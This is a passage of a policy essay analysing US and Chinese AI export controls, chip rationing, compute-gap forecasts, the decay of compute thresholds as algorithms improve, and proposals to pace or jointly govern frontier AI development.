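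The H200, which the United States made available in January 2026, is a far better chip, and Chinese companies had less reason to call it a cast-off. But in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that the number of licensed buyers was growing at the time and describes scrutiny in both Washington and Beijing.

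American delay explains part of this, but probably not most of it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes Kessler pressing his staff to approve the sales faster. Chinese companies also needed import permission from their government, which granted it case by case.

By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and a few other companies expected similar shipments (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). The American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In practice this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*).

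Reports since then suggest little change. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not moving, which seems to conflict with the August deliveries unless shipments had stopped again or were too small to count. The latest figure, from EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* in mid-November, is an estimated 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong. This is a rough number from a minor outlet. If it is right, the stock equals the full allowance of six companies and is thirty times what ByteDance and Tencent had received in August. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would need about 900 megawatts.

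Chinese users clearly want H200s. EconoTimes reported that in October a university agreed to pay 437,350 yuan, roughly $60,000, for each of two H200s, and that a dealer quoted about three times the price of a year earlier for an eight-chip server. The companies and universities would accept the American offer today, but their government is limiting how much of it they can take.

A ration of this size makes sense for a government that wants to help its best developers without losing the market for Chinese chips. Ten thousand H200s are useful to ByteDance because, on the earlier assumptions, they could perform 10^26 operations in just under ten months. But the ration leaves most demand to domestic suppliers, whose sales pay for their next designs. Beijing seems to treat American chips as a supplement while it develops its own replacements, which is close to the opposite of accepting the line.

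When Beijing keeps H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse, Chinese laboratories can't train on them, so China itself is enforcing part of the American denial of chips. This partly helps a leader that only wants to slow China for a year or two, but it will hurt the leader later if the protected market produces chips that Washington can't withhold.

### China's own line

Beijing was preparing controls on its own AI while it criticised American controls. In June and July 2026, the commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) cites three people familiar with the talks. Participants discussed limits on both closed and open models, and officials raised the idea of treating the theft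 or leak of AI technology as a national security offence. Two of the sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests.

Ten days after that report, China's president made a more generous offer, calling for open source and sharing in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Xi, 2026, *Full text*, official transcript). He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. The weather system is a good example of benefit sharing, because flood warnings save lives without giving anyone the means to build a frontier model.

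According to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026), Beijing wants to keep its most valuable technology under control and also to make the rest of the world depend on Chinese technology, and these aims compete. That description would fit American policy almost as well.

On October 16, China's commerce ministry published the controls as a draft, which would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). The public could comment until November 15. Until the final version takes effect, companies have to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. Stan (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax soon received clearance to take their models abroad.

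China's commerce ministry said it would draw the line based on whether restricted technology itself moves from China to another country (凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

| How a foreigner would get the technology or its benefits | Treatment in China's draft |
|---|---|
| Products made with it | No control |
| Using a restricted model through a website, app or other hosted service | No control |
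| Technology already public through open source or research papers | No control |
| A new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| A restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A restricted model installed locally abroad in other ways | Licence needed, except for lightweight versions on users' devices |
| Technology for finding software flaws with AI | Licence needed |
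| Technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI | Prohibited |

A hospital in Jakarta could therefore use a restricted Chinese model over the internet without any licence. If it wanted the full model on its own servers, so that nobody could cut off its access, the Chinese developer would have to apply to Beijing for a licence. Apart from its generous treatment of open source, the draft controls only benefits that can't be revoked once shared. It also plainly exempts hosted use, while BIS has left open whether such use is exempt from its own rules.

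The draft's biotechnology rules follow a similar pattern. A Chinese company could not sell its platform for making cell and gene therapies, but it could use the platform to do research or manufacturing for foreign clients. Exports of restricted technology for public health emergencies or humanitarian relief would get automatic licences.

### Accepting the principle or copying the practice

Beijing may accept the principle behind the American line. The commerce ministry justified its draft partly by international practice, noting that all the major economies control such exports to some degree. After making that argument, Beijing can't easily claim that withholding dangerous technology is always illegitimate. The two countries also share some concerns. China would prohibit exports of technology for AI-written malicious code, and American developers filter requests to write exploits.

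But governments often do things that they condemn in others, and China has used American methods against the United States before. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, China's rare earth rule of October 2025 drew on an American rule that covers foreign goods made with American technology. Trivium China (2026) describes a proposal by Chinese researchers, explicitly modelled on American practice, for deciding which technologies to restrict. The researchers had concluded that the American system works, but they may not have thought it fair, since they complained in the same work of "systemic suppression" by the West.

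China can also use its controls to bargain. If the United States wants access to Chinese gene-therapy technology, China can offer to relax its list in return for chips. The draft would be useful for this whether or not anyone in the ministry believed in the principle.

The ministry says the draft is not aimed at any country, and most entries describe a technology by technical specifications. The American rule of November, by contrast, depends on where a customer has its headquarters. If Beijing really objects to being singled out, it might tolerate an American line defined by technology and applied to everyone, and its own draft is a rough model for one. However, the draft would favour members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a body that China launched in July, by giving them easier access to technology for training and joint projects.

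Chinese scholars do not seem to separate the American offer of benefits from the denial of capability. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes restricting chips and promoting American AI packages as two tracks of one strategy that also spreads American standards. The description is accurate, and a recipient that sees the offer this way will be slow to treat it as a concession.

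### Third countries

The five countries that BIS placed under licensing in November have to weigh access to American chips against selling to Chinese customers and, increasingly, buying from Chinese suppliers. Two of them, Singapore and Malaysia, had already helped enforce American restrictions. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that were sent on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit for exports and transshipments of high-performance American AI chips.

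Policing is better evidence of acceptance than a friendly statement, because it takes effort and annoys a large trading partner. It did not spare either country the licence requirement. BIS evidently thought that too many chips were still getting through, and the suspicions about Megaspeed in Singapore support that view. But other governments, such as Thailand's or Brazil's, may conclude that cooperating gains them little if they will face the requirement anyway.

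Signed commitments have the same weakness. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that have declared they will cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centers. Singapore signed the declaration in December 2025 and India in February 2026. The declaration carries no penalties, so signing it shows goodwill more than acceptance of any particular restriction. Singapore also received no exemption in November, despite having signed.

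India has kept its options open by signing with Washington while continuing to support applications built on open models. This looked prudent in June, when Indian companies lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 although nobody had accused India of anything. General assurances from American officials will not remove the worry that this could happen again. A rule guaranteeing existing civilian customers, say, 90 days' notice before an order cuts off their access would do more, because customers could see whether Washington had kept it.

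Chinese AI was the obvious alternative, but within a month of the June order customers learned that Beijing might restrict China's best models too. The Straits Times noted that such restrictions would probably raise costs for many businesses. A company that has already downloaded an open Chinese model can keep using it, but can't be sure of getting the next one.

China is nevertheless competing for these countries' loyalty. *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum* (Lim and Lim, 2026) reports that WAICO began with 29 founding members. Xi plans cooperation centres, including one with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and one with the BRICS group. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand belong to ASEAN, and Brazil, India and Indonesia belong to BRICS, so India and all five countries under the new licence requirement would each have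 access to at least one centre.

A country can join a Chinese organisation without rejecting the American line. Membership requires little, and a country can send engineers to a course in Shanghai while its banks use American models. Hardware orders will be stronger evidence. Tan reports that China's semiconductor exports in June 2026 were worth 122 percent more than a year earlier, and its computing equipment exports 53 percent more. Most of these exports are probably ordinary electronics, and rising chip prices may account for part of the increase, so the figures do not show that buyers are replacing Nvidia. If Indonesian and Brazilian data centers started to order Chinese AI chips in large numbers after November, that would be a clear sign that the licence requirement was driving them away.

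### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the remote-access rule took effect and two days after the threat of countermeasures. The meeting was still warm, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but it left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

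The main result on AI concerned weapons. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

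Earlier meetings in 2026 had a similar balance. According to Stan, the presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September the presidents agreed on the channel and promised more work on tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods.

The agreement in Shenzhen does not seem to have covered access to technology. China did not accept limits on the AI it may build, and the United States did not promise it any services, medicines or chips. The agreement is about how states use AI, and Vaynman and Volpe thought limits on use more practical than limits on possession. Each side gives up little, since generals in both countries have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, and nobody has proposed a way to tell whether the other side is complying. The agreement shows that the two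 governments can still talk about AI, but it is hardly any evidence of whether China would accept second place.

### Any line, or this one?

The record so far fits two explanations. Beijing may reject any line that Washington draws alone, because it will not let a rival decide how powerful China can become. Or it may object to this particular line, because Washington has moved it so often and it affects so much ordinary business.

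The case for a general refusal is partly that China sought self-reliance years before the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and published its "Made in China 2025" plan for industrial self-reliance in 2015. It also rationed the H200, even though that chip was much better than the H20 and Chinese companies were eager to buy it. A government that mainly wanted better terms would probably have let them buy more.

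Chinese companies bought reduced versions of Nvidia's chips from 2022 until early 2025, and Beijing mostly let them, which was fairly close to accepting a middle tier. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were discouraging purchases of the H20, but the pressure became much stronger in the summer of 2025, after Washington had banned the chip, allowed it again, and said it hoped to make Chinese developers dependent. The newsletter AI Central lists further changes, including a partial relaxation in December 2025 and a March 2026 bill in Congress to build tracking technology into chips. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that controls meant for a narrow set of security-critical technologies have widened to cover large parts of the semiconductor and computing industries. A Chinese minister who approved a plan based on American chips in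 any of these years would have had to revise it within months.

The timing of the stronger pressure is consistent with two explanations, because Chinese chips were improving while American behaviour changed. Beijing may have been reacting to that behaviour, or it may have tolerated American chips only until Huawei and others offered an acceptable replacement.

Future events could separate them.

| If this happened | Beijing rejects any American line | Beijing rejects this line |
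|---|---|---|
| Washington left its chip rules unchanged for two years | China would keep rationing imports | Imports would rise towards the licensed amounts |
| BIS exempted medical imaging from licensing | China would still push its hospitals towards domestic chips | Hospitals would buy American, with official permission |
| Chinese chip production fell short of plans | Imports would rise until production recovered | Imports would depend more on American policy |
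| Washington proposed the same limits as a joint rule that also bound American companies | China might negotiate, since it would share control | China would still object if the rule changed often or covered ordinary business |

Analysts could make the comparison with domestic production without diplomacy, by checking whether monthly import approvals follow Chinese chip output or changes in American rules. A few years of data might be enough, if customs records haven't been falsified and smuggling doesn't hide too much of the trade.

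Testing a stable rule would be harder, because the United States would have to leave the rule unchanged. Since January 2025 no major American policy on AI chips for China has gone two years without a change, and if the Chinese government expects another reversal, it has little reason to reveal what it would accept.

China would probably keep building its own chips and frontier models wherever the United States drew the line, because it wanted that independence before there was a line. How many American chips and services it uses in the meantime seems to depend more on how the US government behaves. If so, a steadier and narrower line could lead China to accept more of the benefits on offer, but it would not stop China from competing.

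## Keeping the line in place as AI improves

The line can stop working as AI improves, even if everyone obeys it. The capabilities the leader withholds get cheaper to reproduce, so more governments, companies and criminals can obtain them. The services it offers also get stronger and start to matter for weapons. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for the release. But a hospital in Jakarta that pays for help with its letters may now be using a model that could also break into hospital computer systems if those safeguards failed.

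Both changes push the leader to withhold more. If it tightens its rules each time, it will eventually withhold most of the benefits too.

### Why controls weaken on their own

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, models the falling cost of acquiring withheld capabilities. Each actor in the model compares a capability's value with that cost. Once somebody has demonstrated the capability at the frontier, the cost tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring. The governments that run the controls will let only some of them have it, so they have to stop a growing number of others. The controls can therefore weaken even if policy stays the same.

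An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose five states would each pay up to $1 billion for a model that can break into power grids. Another 20 states and companies would pay up to $100 million each, 200 criminal groups up to $10 million, and 5,000 small gangs up to $1 million. Building the model costs $500 million at first, and each year the cost falls to a sixth of the previous year's level.

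| Year | Cost without controls | Actors willing to pay it | Actors willing if controls raise the cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | $83 million | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | $14 million | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | $2.3 million | 225 | 25 |
| 4 | $390,000 | 5,225 | 225 |

Controls that raise the cost tenfold delay each jump by a year or two but don't prevent it. In year 5, all 5,225 actors want the model despite the controls. If watching one actor costs $10 million a year, watching all of them costs about $52 billion a year.

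Sytsma concludes that export controls and rules on cloud access give governments a limited amount of time. They can extend it by investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. For example, inspecting a few chip factories costs about the same however many people want chips, while checking every data center's customers costs more with each new customer.

Sytsma also finds that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. In the example, the regime collapses only if the cost keeps falling, there are far more willing actors than governments can tolerate, and monitoring costs more with each extra actor. Washington can't do much about the falling cost, because researchers in many countries contribute to it. But it can choose cheaper forms of monitoring and make the capability less valuable to an attacker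 by protecting power grids better.

The time gained should go into such defences, and into guarding the inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm. Sytsma expects that some of these inputs may remain scarce and controllable after the models no longer are. This advice suits biology well, because somebody with a design for a dangerous virus still needs DNA, laboratory equipment and practical skill, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their orders. If those checks work, the leader can relax its biology filters, which would give a drug laboratory in Jakarta a more useful model.

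The advice is harder to apply to hacking, which needs little more than a computer and a target with a flaw, so most of the effort has to go into fixing flaws. It also hardly helps a leader that fears a rival's power in general, because the inputs that turn China's AI into military strength are its own factories, engineers and soldiers.

### How fast a fixed limit decays

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms have been getting about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years.

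The November 2026 rule lets a data center provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 758 H100s without a licence. In 90 days, these can perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, one forty-third of 10^26. If the compute needed to train an equally good model falls sixfold each year, the same cluster could train a model as good as today's 10^26-operation model in 90 days after about 2.1 years. The rule would therefore permit this by the end of 2028 if BIS left the limit unchanged.

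The calculation assumes that the chips work at 40 percent of full speed, that the company renting them knows the latest methods, and that those methods help a small cluster as much as a large one. Changing these assumptions gives different dates, though most are only a year or so apart.

| Change | Years until a cluster at the limit can do it |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 3.4 |
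| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 1.6 |
| Training lasts 180 days instead of 90 | 1.7 |
| Newer chips with the same total TPP train on 4-bit numbers | 1.3 |
| BIS makes the limit ten times lower | 3.4 |

Lowering the limit tenfold gains only about 15 months. It would reduce the cluster to 76 H100s, a size many universities and hospital groups might want for themselves.

The decay may be slower, for two reasons. First, the best methods may stay secret inside American companies. Second, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. If these innovations help large clusters more, a developer with 758 chips gets less than the full sixfold gain.

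The leader's models will also have improved by 2028, so a rival with today's frontier model would still be two years behind. That may satisfy a leader that only wants to stay ahead, but it doesn't help one that fears a particular danger, such as a model that can design a virus.

### How much the chip gap could widen

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates how different American policies would change the compute gap, the ratio of the compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese companies. In one scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the largest American cloud companies. In the other, the administration and Congress strictly enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales.

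| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement roughly doubles the compute gap between the United States and China in 2027. By 2030, how well Chinese factories perform matters at least as much as American policy. Under strict enforcement, the United States would have 17 times China's compute if those factories performed poorly, but only five times if they performed well.

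These estimates also help test the main objection to strict controls, that they encourage China to build its own chips faster. If China's output would grow slowly with access to rented American compute but quickly without it, the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would then have given the United States a larger lead for only a few years.

An earlier forecast supports the slow case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that even if Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, produced four million AI chips in 2027, those chips would have only about 2 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. But Huawei is not the only Chinese chipmaker, and Nvidia supplies the whole world, so the figure makes China's position look somewhat worse than it is.

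Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in the president's circle will keep Washington from committing to either. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expect stricter rules, citing the measures Washington took in November and further bills in Congress.

A large lead in chips may give only a short lead in model quality. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and Chinese developers learn the new methods as soon as Americans do, doubling the compute gap delays a Chinese model of given quality by less than five months. But compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. With 12 times the chips, the United States could run about 12 times as many software agents of equal quality, and that advantage would last as long as the chip gap did. A very wide gap also gives the leader less reason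 to keep any bargain.

### Does AI that builds AI make a short lead decisive?

A five-month delay, which would hardly matter for most technologies, might matter a great deal for AI if models can build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Research hasn't necessarily sped up as much, since a lot of the code may contribute little. According to Rhodium Group, models can't yet build their successors without human help, but may be getting close.

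Suppose the leader is six months ahead. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, its methods are about 2.4 times as efficient as the rival's. If AI researchers then make progress four times as fast in both countries, a six-month lead is worth two years of progress at the old rate, and the leader's methods are 36 times as efficient. The rival still reaches the same point six months later, but by then the leader may have used its better models to find ways through the rival's defences or to pull further ahead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the belief among strategic planners that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work) would dominate for a hundred years.

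If this is right, even a few months of denial could matter a great deal, and some forms of sharing would be much more dangerous. The leader would have a strong reason to withhold coding agents from everyone in China, because those agents can help automate AI research.

Others doubt that a short lead would be decisive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and some other technology leaders treat self-improvement as a normal step in AI development, according to Rhodium Group. They think tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American chips. Nvidia would also sell more chips without tighter controls. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Mark Riedl complained that the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train", and the magazine noted that sceptics see Anthropic's warnings as business strategy. Rhodium Group's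 *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief in Washington that the United States can lock in its advantage.

Even a much better model might not give a country power quickly. New missiles need factories and tests, and a rival that is six months behind can steal the model's weights or copy published methods. A state with nuclear weapons can also threaten to use them if it sees that the balance of power is about to shift permanently.

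The effect of chip controls depends on how much compute AI research needs. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of compute holds back frontier research. If each new idea needs a large experiment, a country with 12 times the chips can test many more ideas, and chip controls slow the rival's research. But the leader would run short of chips too, which would limit how fast its AI could improve itself. If good ideas need few chips, progress could be explosive, but a rival with few chips could make rapid progress too. Chip controls therefore work best when research needs a lot of compute, which is also when the leader is least likely to gain a sudden, decisive lead.

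Faster progress also makes the line ineffective sooner. If algorithms improved four times as fast, a cluster at the November limit could train the equivalent of today's 10^26 model about six months from now, instead of 2.1 years from now.

The value of denial also depends on when AI transforms the economy or warfare. ICLE, an American research centre on law and economics, sets out the argument that if this takes ten years or more, China will probably have developed its own chip industry, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue and sped up China's efforts. If it happens within a few years, the controls could limit how much AI China can run at the critical time. Evidence from 2026 makes the shorter period more plausible, because AI is clearly helping to build AI, but it does not show that the leading country will stay ahead.

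### Rules for moving the line

The leader could set a fixed numerical threshold in law. Companies can plan around it, and officials can't easily extend it in response to lobbying or panic. But the capability available below the threshold keeps rising, as the November limit shows.

Setting a very low compute threshold only postpones the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that all countries ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The ban would cover the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could legally train an equally good model after about nine months. The proposed agreement therefore lets governments change the thresholds and also restricts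 research into better algorithms.

A fixed limit can also start to deny people ordinary benefits as everyday products improve and exceed it. The GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold to gamers in 2022, exceeded the American limit of 4,800 TPP.

If BIS wanted to hold capability constant instead, it would have to divide its limit by six each year. The 758 H100s would become 126 after one year and 21 after two. If models also became six times as efficient to run each year, Chinese companies could still serve 2026-quality models to about as many people as before, but they could offer better models to only a few people. BIS would also have to look for clusters that fit in a single room.

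A limit can instead move with the frontier. The leader might wait a year before releasing each model, or sell chips half as fast as its best. The cap on H200 sales to China already works similarly, since it rises with American supply.

Such a rule controls the capability gap between countries, regardless of how dangerous a model is. Last year's model may be the first that can help a beginner make a virus, and the rule would still release it on schedule. The rule can also become stricter without anyone changing it, if progress speeds up. At the present pace, a one-year delay leaves recipients with algorithms one-sixth as efficient as the leader's. If progress became four times as fast, the same delay would leave them with algorithms about 1/1,300 as efficient. Somebody also has to decide where the frontier is. If officials count models that companies use only internally, they can claim that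 the frontier is far ahead and hold older models back for longer.

Restrictions based on tested capabilities target the danger most directly. A government could restrict any model that can, for example, break into a well-defended network, and leave weaker models alone. Better algorithms don't make this kind of rule outdated, because it doesn't depend on how many operations the training took. But tests can miss abilities that users discover later, and they can't stop a rival from training its own model.

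They can also lead to the broadest denial, in which even hospitals get no new models. Hacking relies on general skills, so every good new model may eventually fail the test, and a rule that withholds whole models would then withhold them all. *How powerful AIs get cheap* predicted that once somebody demonstrated strategically important capabilities, security officials would find it hard to leave them in private hands. The order against Fable 5 in June fits that prediction. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government needs an option between those two extremes.

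One such option is to test what a model adds to the tools people already have. If an open Chinese model can write the same exploits as an American model, withholding the American model does little good, and the restriction should end. If the American model can do something new, the developer can filter that ability first and withhold the model only if the filter fails. Testers would have to repeat the comparison every few months, since what counts as new changes quickly.

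An expiry date should counteract creep, because restrictions lapse unless officials justify them again. But renewal can become routine. When the main American law on export controls lapsed in 2001, President Bush kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency. He and his successors renewed the emergency every year, even after Congress passed a new law in 2018. Officials have a reason to keep renewing restrictions, because they get blamed for a disaster that a restriction could have prevented, and rarely for a treatment that arrived late because of one. Renewal would therefore have to require fresh evidence of danger, preferably from someone outside the agency that enforces the rule. Rivals can also see from a published expiry date how long they have to wait.

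Finally, several governments could review the line together. China might accept a joint line more readily than an American one. Scher and colleagues propose a council that starts with the United States and China and can admit other powerful states, with a technical body to run the checks. The council would be small so that it could change the thresholds quickly. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can limit the development and release of frontier AI in ways that auditors can verify.

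But a vote over the line is a form of power, which the leader may not want to share. If either side can veto a change, one government may keep an outdated restriction in place to win a concession on something else. The two powers also have a common interest in keeping others behind. They could agree on a threshold that suits them both but restricts Indonesia's access to AI much more than safety requires, so countries without frontier developers would need some say in the review.

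For hosted services, repeated tests with a short expiry date seem the most promising, because a host can change its filters within days. Testing doesn't work for chips, because it can't show how a buyer will use them. A chip limit that follows the frontier is probably better, with a regular review in case the gap between the two has become larger or smaller than intended.

### Withholding a model from everyone

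A leader could also hold back the most powerful models everywhere, including at home, to avoid singling out any country. Two American companies proposed versions of this on November 30, 2026.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also signed, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI developers would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

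OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it for any model with little computing power, but it measures general ability, so limiting it would restrict a model's usefulness for cancer research as much as for hacking. Later training could also make a model much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of text.

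Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait. The company has also delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

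A two-week wait with each new generation of Claude would add very little time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations will come between self-improvement and the most dangerous levels of capability. Six such waits would add 84 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei does call the wait an experiment and a first small step.

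The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes much further. Every country, including the United States, would stop training more powerful models, perhaps for decades, and any group of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead. People could go on using existing AI, so hospitals in Jakarta and Shanghai would keep the services they have, but no country would get the benefits of better models. Governments that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

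Beijing might find it easier to accept a rule that also denies Americans frontier capability, since it would no longer be agreeing to second place. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint at the frontier is the rational choice for both countries. Third countries would find such a rule less insulting than the order of June 2026, which set out to exclude only foreigners.

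This advantage largely disappears if the leader keeps using the model internally. Suppose an American company decides that a new model is too dangerous to sell, but lets its own researchers use it. Hospitals in Ohio and Shanghai both go without the model, but the United States still gets a better next model, and its armed forces might ask for access too. From Beijing's point of view, this is ordinary denial that also applies to some American customers. It could be worse for China than a public release, because Chinese developers can learn something from a model they can use.

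Amodei's waiting period stops Anthropic from using a new model to improve later ones for 14 days. That is the internal use that would worry a rival most, but the waiting period doesn't cover other internal uses. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls in place, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he asks Congress to pass three bills that would restrain China, including the Chip Security Act. As Rhodium Group explains the reasoning, if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can slow down only if China does too. Both countries would then move more slowly, but the United States would stay ahead, so China would have little reason to see the arrangement as equal.

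An equal rule would have to cover internal and military use, and each side would need to check the other. Scher lists 28 methods for verifying limits on AI research, including resident auditors, rewards for whistleblowers and AI systems that look through a company's code. Verification is difficult because much of the research needs so little equipment. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have worked out about half of the innovations in two leading models with fewer than eight H100 chips. Inspectors could probably find a secret training run of 10^26 operations, but not every small cluster used to test ideas.

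Banning internal use would also deprive the rest of the world of some benefits. A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself can still use it to find drugs and repair software, then share the results, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. A complete ban would reassure Beijing more, but patients everywhere would wait longer for drugs. One compromise would let companies use a withheld model for a published list of purposes, such as medicine and software repair, while auditors from both countries check that nobody uses it to build the next model or plan for war. The United States would have to show Chinese auditors some of what its best model does, and China would have to trust that its auditors had seen enough.
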